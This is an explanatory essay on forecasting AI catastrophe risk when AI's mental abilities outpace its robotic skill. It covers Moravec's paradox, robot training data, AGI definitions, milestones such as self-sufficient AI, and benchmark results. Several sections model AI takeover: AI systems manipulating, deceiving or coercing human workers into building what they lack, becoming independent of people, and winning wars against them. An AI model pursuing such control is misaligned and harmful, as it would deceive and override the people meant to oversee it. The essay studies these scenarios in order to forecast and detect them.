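# Forecasting civilisational risk from AI when thinking and physical skill advance at different speeds

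## Why machine thinking and machine movement advance at different speeds

Forecasting civilisational risk from artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how likely AI is to cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe, such as the death of most people or the permanent loss of human control over the world, and when. The danger in any given year depends on both AI's mental and physical abilities, which are improving at different speeds. As of late 2026, AI systems do much expert mental work, while robots still fail at most manual tasks outside controlled settings. It therefore no longer works well to use the common shortcut of forecasting one date, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most tasks as well as people can.

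### Cognitive and physical capability

Cognitive capability is what an AI system can do through a computer alone, such as research, coding, planning and persuasion. Physical capability is what machines can do to physical objects and materials without human hands. It covers every actuator (any device that turns a signal into physical action), so it includes robot arms, valves and vehicles as well as humanoid robots.

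Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists the main parts of a robot: actuators, sensors, a control system that decides how to respond to the sensor readings, structural materials, a power source, and computing fast enough to act in time. A forecaster can group these into a controller (the software and computing that turn sensor readings into commands) and a body (everything the commands work through). Physical capability also depends on how many machines exist.

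Weakness in any one of these limits what machines can do physically. Surgeons already operate through remotely controlled robots that need no AI, so a good body can exist long before a good artificial controller does. A skilled controller can do little with a gripper that cannot detect an object slipping. A perfect robot in a laboratory would hardly change what machines can do to the world unless it were built in large numbers, such as ten million.

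### Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary explanation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the gap between machine thinking and machine movement in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

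The observation that machine thinking and machine movement advance at different speeds came out of laboratory experience. Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs for pure reasoning already performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. About two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that played grandmaster-level chess when someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could build only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

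Moravec attributed the gap between machine thinking and machine movement to evolution. Human ancestors survived by seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for these tasks. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. People overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times weaker at perception and movement.

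If so, faster computers should have closed much of the gap. Moravec had believed this since the 1970s, when work on stereo vision showed that a mainframe was far too slow to do even a simple version in real time (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). In the 1991 essay, Moravec estimated that a first general-purpose robot would need a billion operations per second and that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. Moravec also predicted that robots would clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010. Those robots did not arrive, even though a single modern AI chip, the H100, now matches or exceeds Moravec's figure for the entire brain.

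Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, reworks the argument so that it doesn't depend on raw computing power. Erdil calculates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, about 250,000 times as much. Genes can therefore specify the brain's layout, its learning rules and a few instincts, but the rest of what a brain knows must come from experience.

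A brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, and a person lives roughly a billion (10^9) seconds by age 30, so "training" an adult brain takes about 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computation and far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would beat people at everything. They do not, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks. Erdil expects these to be tasks that rely on skills that are both evolutionarily old and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as perception and movement. Basic communication is also old, but talking well brought little advantage among animals that talked badly, and computers overtook people at it easily. Moravec's version of the argument relied on age alone, so it could not explain this case.

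Strong natural selection on a trait leaves people much alike in it, and a skill in which everyone is alike looks easy. Mathematicians can differ tenfold in productivity, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. Erdil therefore uses the gap between typical and best performers after equal training as a rough predictor, and expects automation sooner where the gap is wider. Early candidates include the reasoning parts of research, software engineering, writing, digital art and the parts of management that people can do remotely. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work demands perception or dexterity. Working in person does not by itself put a job in this later group, since teachers and pharmacists also work in person and Erdil does not count their jobs as demanding in either respect.

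Commenting on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stuart Buck objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players far surpass ordinary people in motor skill. Another commenter replied that evolution shaped walking and running, not gymnastics, and that an average 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, compared with two for the record, whereas extra time would rarely help the same person beat a chess champion. This reply limits the predictor to ancient skills. A forecaster must first decide which skills count as ancient, and could make that choice to fit the theory to the answer.

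In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to apply the idea to a whole economy. He used three AI models to score more than 19,000 job tasks from a US government database on four features: variation in human performance, abundance of data, reliance on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and the brain's remaining advantage in learning methods. Management, science and engineering were rated most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction least. This agrees with Erdil, but it is weak confirmation because the instructions to the models contained the theory, and Schaal did not compare the scores with a record of which tasks employers had automated.

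### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and persistent critic of AI prediction, thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot the results. AI researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them. They overlook thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. With those tasks left out, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will inevitably seem inversely related.

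An older forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reaches the milder conclusion that how hard a task is for humans tells us little about how hard it is for computers. Erdil rejects this too, in the belief that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles and that the same tasks would tend to be hard for both if natural selection had not favoured some skills so heavily.

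Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be recent, but it may also depend on everything animal brains learned earlier. If so, abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could master easily. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains with complete rules. Computer vision was once a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, its performance improved sharply because of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) on graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and people who rely on the paradox for reassurance would not expect it.

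The sampling argument succeeds against the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is weaker against a forecast of catastrophe, which concerns particular tasks that matter regardless of the paradox, such as mining, wiring, growing food and repairing machines. Robots struggle with that work, whatever the cause. Narayanan's further claim, that reasoning in open-ended fields like law and research was still "very much unsolved", also looks weak after a year in which AI systems took on much expert work. The example of vision is a stronger objection, because it shows that a skill can resist machines for decades and then be mastered within a couple of years. The present gap therefore doesn't show how long it will last.

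### Explanations that do not rest on evolution

Several more ordinary causes would produce the same gap even if Moravec and Erdil were wrong about the brain. These causes are also easier to track from year to year.

Roboticists complain most about the shortage of data. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, and *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text. No such stock exists for robots. A training example for a robot pairs camera images and the machine's own state with the movement that should come next. The model predicts that movement, often as a set of joint angles, and the training program corrects the model by the size of its error. Somebody has to produce the correct movements for these examples, whereas text already contains the next word that a language model learns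 to predict.

Robot training data has usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the movement of every motor. This occupies both a robot and a worker, the worker often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and much of the resulting data is useless for training. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset then reported came to about one year.

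Companies have since found a cheaper source of robot training data in cameras and sensors worn by people at work. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports on a startup that pays gig workers to film themselves and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories. According to 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* on the news site Huxiu, sewing workers at a Chinese clothing factory earn an extra ten yuan an hour for wearing a head camera, and the retailer JD.com plans to gather ten million hours of such video within two years. NVIDIA holds a million hours of motion data and has released a tenth of it, according to O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

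Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 876 million hours. NVIDIA's collection comes to 114 years and JD.com's target to roughly 1,140, a little over 1% of Goldberg's figure. Measured in hours alone, meeting that target would reduce the shortfall from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of about 90. But the hours are not equivalent, because video of a human hand does not record force, touch or the torques that a particular robot's joints would need. It is also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a language model does.

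There is some evidence that recordings from wearable devices can substitute for robot data. According to *GEN-1*, the robotics company Generalist pretrains its models on these recordings, without any robot data, and then adds about an hour of robot data for each task. Its earlier model succeeded 64% of the time on a set of simple tasks, against 19% for a version without the pretraining. The company had already declared robotics "no longer limited by data" in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, when it had 270,000 hours of data. Its own results support the weaker claim that companies can now buy data in bulk and that more data still improves performance.

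Trials are also slow and expensive. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each of them. A robot has to practise in real time, somebody must put the objects back after each attempt, and a failure can break the objects or the machine. Simulation avoids these problems for walking and flying, but Goldberg explains that it is unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically uneven surfaces, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots in commercial use can practise on the job. In four years, the sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, handled over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data. That experience is limited to sorting packages, however, and only general-purpose robots, which nobody has built yet, could gather broad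 experience in this way.

A robot must also act on time. A language model can spend minutes on a question without the question changing, but when a cup slips, the right command a second later is too late. Moving faster makes control harder, as Generalist notes, because friction changes, camera images blur, and the model has less time to compute each movement. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in software, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version. If each step of a fifty-step repair succeeds 99% of the time and the robot cannot recover from an error, it completes the repair about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

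The last cause, which would remain even if engineers solved all the others, is that software can be copied but machines have to be built. Once developers have trained a powerful AI system, they can run millions of copies in parallel, whereas millions of perfect humanoid robots would take years to build, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The copies need chips, which also have to be manufactured, but the same chips can run any model, and data centres already hold large numbers of them. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts the average price of a humanoid robot in 2024 at as much as $200,000. At that price, a million would cost $200 billion.

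The split between controller, body and number of bodies matters because a better controller is software and can reach every compatible machine within days of its release. Physical capability could then jump, and how far depends on how many suitable bodies factories have already built.

### Why one date for AGI cannot serve every risk

Only some AI catastrophes would require robots. An AI system that attacked power grids through their control software would use breakers and valves that people had already installed. To outlast humanity, a population of machines would have to mine ore, run power stations and replace its own worn parts, which would take very large numbers of capable robots. Forethought expects many routes to an AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes) to depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control, so faster growth in robot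 production would make a takeover possible sooner.

Forethought expects that before robots can do most manual work, AI systems will direct human workers, watching through cameras and microphones and giving each worker instructions as they work. Even without robots, an AI system could therefore get things built as long as people were willing to build them or did not know what they were building.

A single date for AGI can't serve as the forecast for every catastrophe. The year in which AI can do the mental work is too early for catastrophes that depend on robots, while the year in which machines can do everything people do is too late for those that need only a computer and a network connection. A forecaster therefore has to ask what physical means each catastrophe requires and when AI systems could first have them.

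## Choosing which outcomes and milestones to forecast

A forecaster has to specify the catastrophe before working out what physical means it requires. Estimates of "AI risk" often mix three outcomes: severe damage to civilisation, AI takeover, and human extinction. These outcomes call for different milestones, which are levels of capability that a forecaster can describe precisely and try to predict the date of.

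### Severe damage, takeover and extinction

Forecasters usually define severe damage by a number of deaths. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* set the threshold at more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. It asked separately about catastrophes from any source and those that AI directly caused. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but the count misses damage that most people survive, such as the collapse of a country's banks and government.

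An AI takeover depends on who holds control, so it can happen whether or not humans survive. Even extinction needs a threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022, defined extinction as a human population below 5,000.

Severe damage and AI takeover can occur separately. A war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill a billion people and leave human governments in charge, while AI systems could conceivably take control with few deaths. Extinction always involves severe damage but not always a takeover. For example, a terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, and the AI systems would then lose power because nobody would be left to run the power stations.

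The estimate depends heavily on which outcome is forecast. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. Both groups rated extinction four to six times less likely than catastrophe, so "the experts' estimate of AI risk" could mean either 12% or 3%.

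The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction unlikely. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt adds that people should act much the same whether they think a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. That is reasonable advice for someone trying to prevent a takeover, but the difference is large for a forecaster. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, the chance of extinction through one is 2% in the first case and 18% in the second. Takeover and extinction may also happen at different dates, because AI systems might be able to rule people long before they could manage without them.

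### What definitions of AGI leave out

Common definitions of AGI count only cognitive work or leave physical work unclear. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, compares two of them in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Wikipedia's covers "virtually all cognitive tasks". OpenAI's requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which could include plumbing and mining but does not mention them. People can also disagree about whether a model meets the cognitive part of a definition. The writer Dean Ball suggested that the model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, but Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit.

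*2025 in AI predictions* records Anthropic's description of "powerful AI", which lists Nobel-level intellectual ability, command of every digital interface that people use at work, long periods of independent reasoning, and an ability to interface with the physical world. An AI system that can send commands to laboratory equipment might satisfy the last item, no matter how few robots exist.

Some people announce AGI without defining it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a test or a standard of evidence. A few of the tests researchers have proposed are physical, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, but the evidence for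 Astra came from puzzles, mathematics, software and computer use. Huang and Brockman may be right about cognitive capability, but none of this evidence bears on whether machines could run a mine.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition of AGI that most clearly excludes physical work. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, assuming they would, expected this in 2050.

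That 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out both the condition and the physical work.

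### The two Metaculus questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The stricter one, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has a robotics condition, which was still there in the copy dated 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The two questions also differ in their other tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
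|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person | Two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges told to ask difficult questions |
| Other tests include | School-level mathematics from images of the exam pages; the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | 90% average accuracy on questions from many fields of expertise; programming problems |
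| Physical work | None | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or an equivalent task, from written instructions |
| Median date, mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In October 2025 the medians were August 2027 and, for the stricter question, October 2033. The stricter question's median has since moved almost three years earlier while the other has barely moved, so the gap between them has shrunk from about six years to three.

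This gap is not the forecasters' estimate of the robotics lag (the time between AI reaching a stated cognitive threshold and machines reaching a stated physical one), because the stricter question also has harder conversation and knowledge tests, and the medians do not show which condition forecasters expect AI to meet last. AI systems long ago passed the level of the weaker question's mathematics test, so its 2027 date probably depends more on whether anyone will organise a suitable Turing test than on what AI can do.

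The Ferrari condition is also a low bar for physical capability. Only one robot has to succeed, and only once. The rules let its makers use whatever actuators suit the job, so the condition mainly tests the controller. It also does not measure how many such robots exist. A laboratory could meet it while machines still could not keep a single power station running.

Metaculus users expect AGI about twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do, even though only the Metaculus definition includes a robotics requirement. The choice of forecasters and the level of cognitive ability required evidently affect the date more than requiring one robot demonstration does.

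### Self-sufficient AI

The milestone Cotra proposed in January 2026, a completely self-sufficient AI population, does include physical work. The population consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. It qualifies if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra describes the same condition as needing no cognitive or physical input from human labour.

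The AI systems would first have to avoid shutting down, which means repairing and eventually replacing power equipment, buildings and chips. They would then have to multiply, which they could do for a while by making their software more efficient and running more copies on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations to run them. To continue for centuries, they would also have to replace exhausted raw materials, cope with their own pollution, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to take new science.

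The definition doesn't require humanoid robots. Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might become self-sufficient without a large stock of robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves.

Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as skill. Deployment means how widely people have put AI systems and robots to work. Suppose an AI system could operate every machine in a power plant, but people still did the construction and maintenance. If those people died, the AI system would have to build and install robots before the electricity failed, and it might not have time.

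Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee thinks getting from a working prototype of a human-like robot to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones would take 10 to 20 years. A definition based on skill alone would have hidden this disagreement, which contributes to the gap between their forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years.

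The milestone will be hard to observe. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody can be sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single threshold, but in a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of any sector into three stages. *Y* is the sector's output when people and AI work together, *A* is its output if all the humans left, and *H* is its output if the AI disappeared.

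- Adequacy: machines alone produce something (*A* > 0).
- Parity: losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans (*A* > *H*).
- Supremacy: output would rise if the humans left (*A* > *Y*).

Cotra illustrates the starting point with farming. If people stopped all farm work, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. If farmers lost their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because most of the output requires both people and machines. An industry can therefore depend heavily on machines that produce nothing without people.

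Suppose a sector produces 100 units with people and AI together, and people would produce 40 without the AI. The sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce one unit, though losing the humans would then cut output by 99%. It reaches parity when machines alone can produce 41 units, when losing the humans would cut output by 59%. It reaches supremacy when machines alone can produce 101. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to the best programs.

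Cotra applies the stages to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI research is the work of improving AI systems. AI production covers everything needed to make and run them, including chip factories, their equipment suppliers, and power plants.

Early in 2026, Cotra judged that AI research had not quite reached adequacy. She thought large teams of AI agents working without humans would probably get stuck within weeks. She was not certain, because no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely do it, so nobody would see AI cross the threshold. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and Cotra expects supremacy to follow within about a year.

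Her path from AI research to AI production depends on AI learning new skills more efficiently. Systems that had improved themselves this far could probably learn mining, electrical engineering and robot control, among other skills, from much less data. The robotics lag would then mostly be the time needed to install AI in enough places and build enough actuators. A forecaster who doubts that better learning would solve robot control should expect a longer lag.

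Adequacy in AI production falls short of self-sufficiency because chips wear out. Suppose the AI systems run on 10 million chips and a fifth fail each year. Machines that make one million chips a year without human help have reached adequacy, but they replace only half of the losses, so the AI population shrinks. It can grow only if they make more than two million. By the time AI systems reached supremacy in AI production, they would long have been self-sufficient. Cotra believes that every country would by then rely on a fully automated military and that AI systems could easily take over the world.

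### AI stack + conflict parity

Cotra's test for self-sufficiency leaves out human resistance. It imagines that humans die in a plague, leaving the machines with intact factories and power lines. In a takeover, people might bomb those factories or cut the power, so a self-sufficient AI population could still lose a war.

Greenblatt's "AI stack + conflict parity" milestone, from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, deals with this by adding warfare. It applies parity to all the activities that go into maintaining and improving the AI stack (the chain of industries behind AI) or into winning wars. These include mining, construction, manufacturing, strategy, tactics, logistics, and research in fields such as energy, biotechnology and robotics. The milestone requires fully autonomous manufacturing.

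Greenblatt makes a slightly different comparison from Cotra, asking whether firing all the humans would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt also allows a short period for converting existing robots and factories to new uses, so deployment matters a little less than it does for self-sufficiency. Greenblatt's median date is late 2034, about two years after Cotra's median for parity in AI production.

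This milestone needs a great many robots, but not AI that beats the best experts at everything. If AI research slowed while factories kept producing robots, there could be enough robots before AI became that capable. The robotics lag, measured from when AI reaches that level, would then be negative.

### Matching each outcome to a milestone

A forecaster can match each outcome to the earliest milestone at which AI systems would have all the physical means that outcome requires. Those means include human labour if AI systems could hire, persuade, deceive or force people to help.

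AI could cause severe damage before any milestone in AI production is reached. The date depends on when AI gains a particular cognitive skill, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the control software of a power grid, and on equipment and helpers that already exist. AI stack + conflict parity is the milestone that most closely matches a takeover by force without human help.

Self-sufficient AI is the natural milestone for extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before then would also destroy themselves. This reasoning assumes that the systems aim to survive and correctly judge whether they can do so without humans. It does not cover an accident, a human group that uses AI to kill everyone, or an AI system that does not aim to survive. Forecasters have to estimate those cases separately, and they could happen before AI is self-sufficient.

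A mismatch between outcome and milestone can make an estimate hard to interpret. Metaculus users give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If machines still needed human labour then, even hostile AI systems would have a reason to keep people alive. The 1% may therefore reflect confidence that AI will be safe, or only a belief that five years is too short for machines to stop needing human labour.

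The main objection to using self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasting takeover risk is that AI systems could take over before they are self-sufficient. Cotra accepts that they might control the world while people still did essential physical work, and that they might then become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. Lee agrees that an AI system could in theory run a whole society through human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but hopes that people would refuse.

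Forecasters therefore need separate dates for a takeover that relies on human labour and one that does not. The first date depends on cognitive capability and on how far people would cooperate, and the second depends on AI stack + conflict parity. Self-sufficiency is still a useful guide to warning signs of the earlier kind of takeover, which relies on human labour. Cotra reasons that even a current model attempting a takeover would try to reduce its dependence on people, and that people could watch for those attempts.

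## Measuring the present gap between mental and manual skill

Most of the milestones that matter for takeover and extinction require physical work that machines cannot yet do. Forecasting when those milestones will occur first requires knowing how capable machines are now at both mental and physical work. Ideally, evaluators would measure both in the same way, recording how often a machine finishes a piece of work without help, how long it takes compared with a skilled person, and how much it costs. They would also measure transfer, which is a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks that were not in its training. Evaluators collect much of this for software and mathematics, but for robots they often have only a success rate, and sometimes only a video.

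### Cognitive capability in late 2026

MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR, requires a model to write a working copy of a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 copied one program in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI and METR estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that makes the model roughly 6 to 49 times as fast. Models copied 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one run.

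In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Mathematicians had proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written out the whole argument in a form that software could verify. Claude did so in 11 days, largely on its own.

A computer can check the work in both cases, but models do less well when a person has to judge the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled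 to pick out the key findings. A forecaster who assumes that AI has already mastered expert mental work will therefore overstate the gap between mental and manual skill.

### Epoch AI's review of robots

Rivière and Denain reviewed robots' physical skill for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026). They chose 14 tasks and looked for the best robot at each, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or that a person steers, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. They gave each task one of five readiness levels.

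| Readiness level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have performed only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability in controlled places | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
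| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, to the required safety and quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting underwater sites |

Robots move around much better than they handle things. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Thousands of autonomous trucks haul material at remote mines. Waymo's roughly 2,500 driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week by late 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

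Warehouse picking is the main exception, because companies can design the warehouse around the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that these machines are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles goods from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people, barely moves from its spot, and calls for a human when it cannot handle an item. If such an arm handled 1,000 items a day, 99% reliability would mean ten calls a day and 99.9% would mean one. Either would be a small burden for a warehouse with staff. A self-sufficient AI population would have no humans to call, so it would need another machine that could handle the items the arm could not.

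Reliability falls quickly when the work needs precision. A roboticist proposed a set of "Olympic" tasks for robots, including turning a key in a lock. The company Physical Intelligence attempted them, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The roboticist had expected some tasks to require a sense of force, but explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the company managed them within months using only cameras. People first steered the robots through each task hundreds of times. The robot's success with the key doesn't show a general ability to use keys. It turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had learned those particular locks.

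Robots also typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work for 20 hours a day. At a fifth of human speed, it would do four hours of human work in that time. If it also fails 48% of its attempts, and a failure takes as long as a success, its useful output drops to about two hours of human work. Slowness is tolerable when nobody is home, but a slow robot that also fails often soon costs more than its work is worth.

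Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, a robot's ability to apply a skill to new objects and places. They found good evidence of transfer for only two of the household tasks, laundry and tidying. For example, Physical Intelligence's robots had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. For most other handling tasks, developers had trained a robot on one set of objects in one place and shown that it worked there. Poor transfer matters less in a factory, which can keep its surroundings fixed, than on a construction site, which changes every day.

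Companies have since reported better transfer. Clark describes a robot from the startup Sunday that completed 778 folds across nine types of garment, with a success rate of 99.1%. Sunday reports that skills its robots practise on its own premises now carry over to homes they have not seen. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure published results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A version that Figure had trained without its recordings of human behaviour did so in 9%. The companies chose the tasks and supplied the figures themselves, but Figure's comparison suggests that more data greatly improves transfer. Transfer is less rare than in February, though a household robot that fails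 in 44% of trials still needs a person nearby.

### Language models as robot controllers

The robots in Epoch AI's review mostly use models that companies built for robotics. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A general-purpose language model could also control a robot. If that worked well, progress in cognitive capability would also improve physical skill, and the gap could close without a separate breakthrough in robotics.

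In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. In a follow-up, *Project Fetch* (2026) by Ilie, Freeman and Troy, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, it took under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

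Those tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera and writing a program to steer it, were mainly programming. Opus 4.7 wrote the software about twenty times faster than the best human team. It failed when it had to bring the ball back with gentle pushes, which requires noticing when the ball rolls off course, working out what the last push did, and adjusting the next one. The human teams had not managed to automate this either, but with practice people could do it with a hand-held controller. The project is a small example of the wider gap between mental and manual skill.

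Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, ran broader tests for Anthropic in July 2026, mostly in simulation. They gave twelve language models several robot bodies and four ways to control them:

- Direct control: the model chooses each force or movement itself.
- Programmatic control: the model writes a program that turns sensor readings into commands.
- Policy control: the model gives high-level commands to a pretrained policy, which is a separate neural network that already knows how to produce the movements.
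- Reinforcement learning: the model sets up a training process in which a new policy learns by trial and error.

When the models directly controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, they almost always failed to complete tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and many models never succeeded. Newer models almost always made some progress towards the goal, but they seldom grasped the object. No model ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up.

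Even these results overstate how well the models could control legged robots in real time, because Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model chose its next action. Real-time control would take about 83 commands a second, and models without extended reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4. A language model would have to become a few hundred times faster or leave the rapid corrections to other software.

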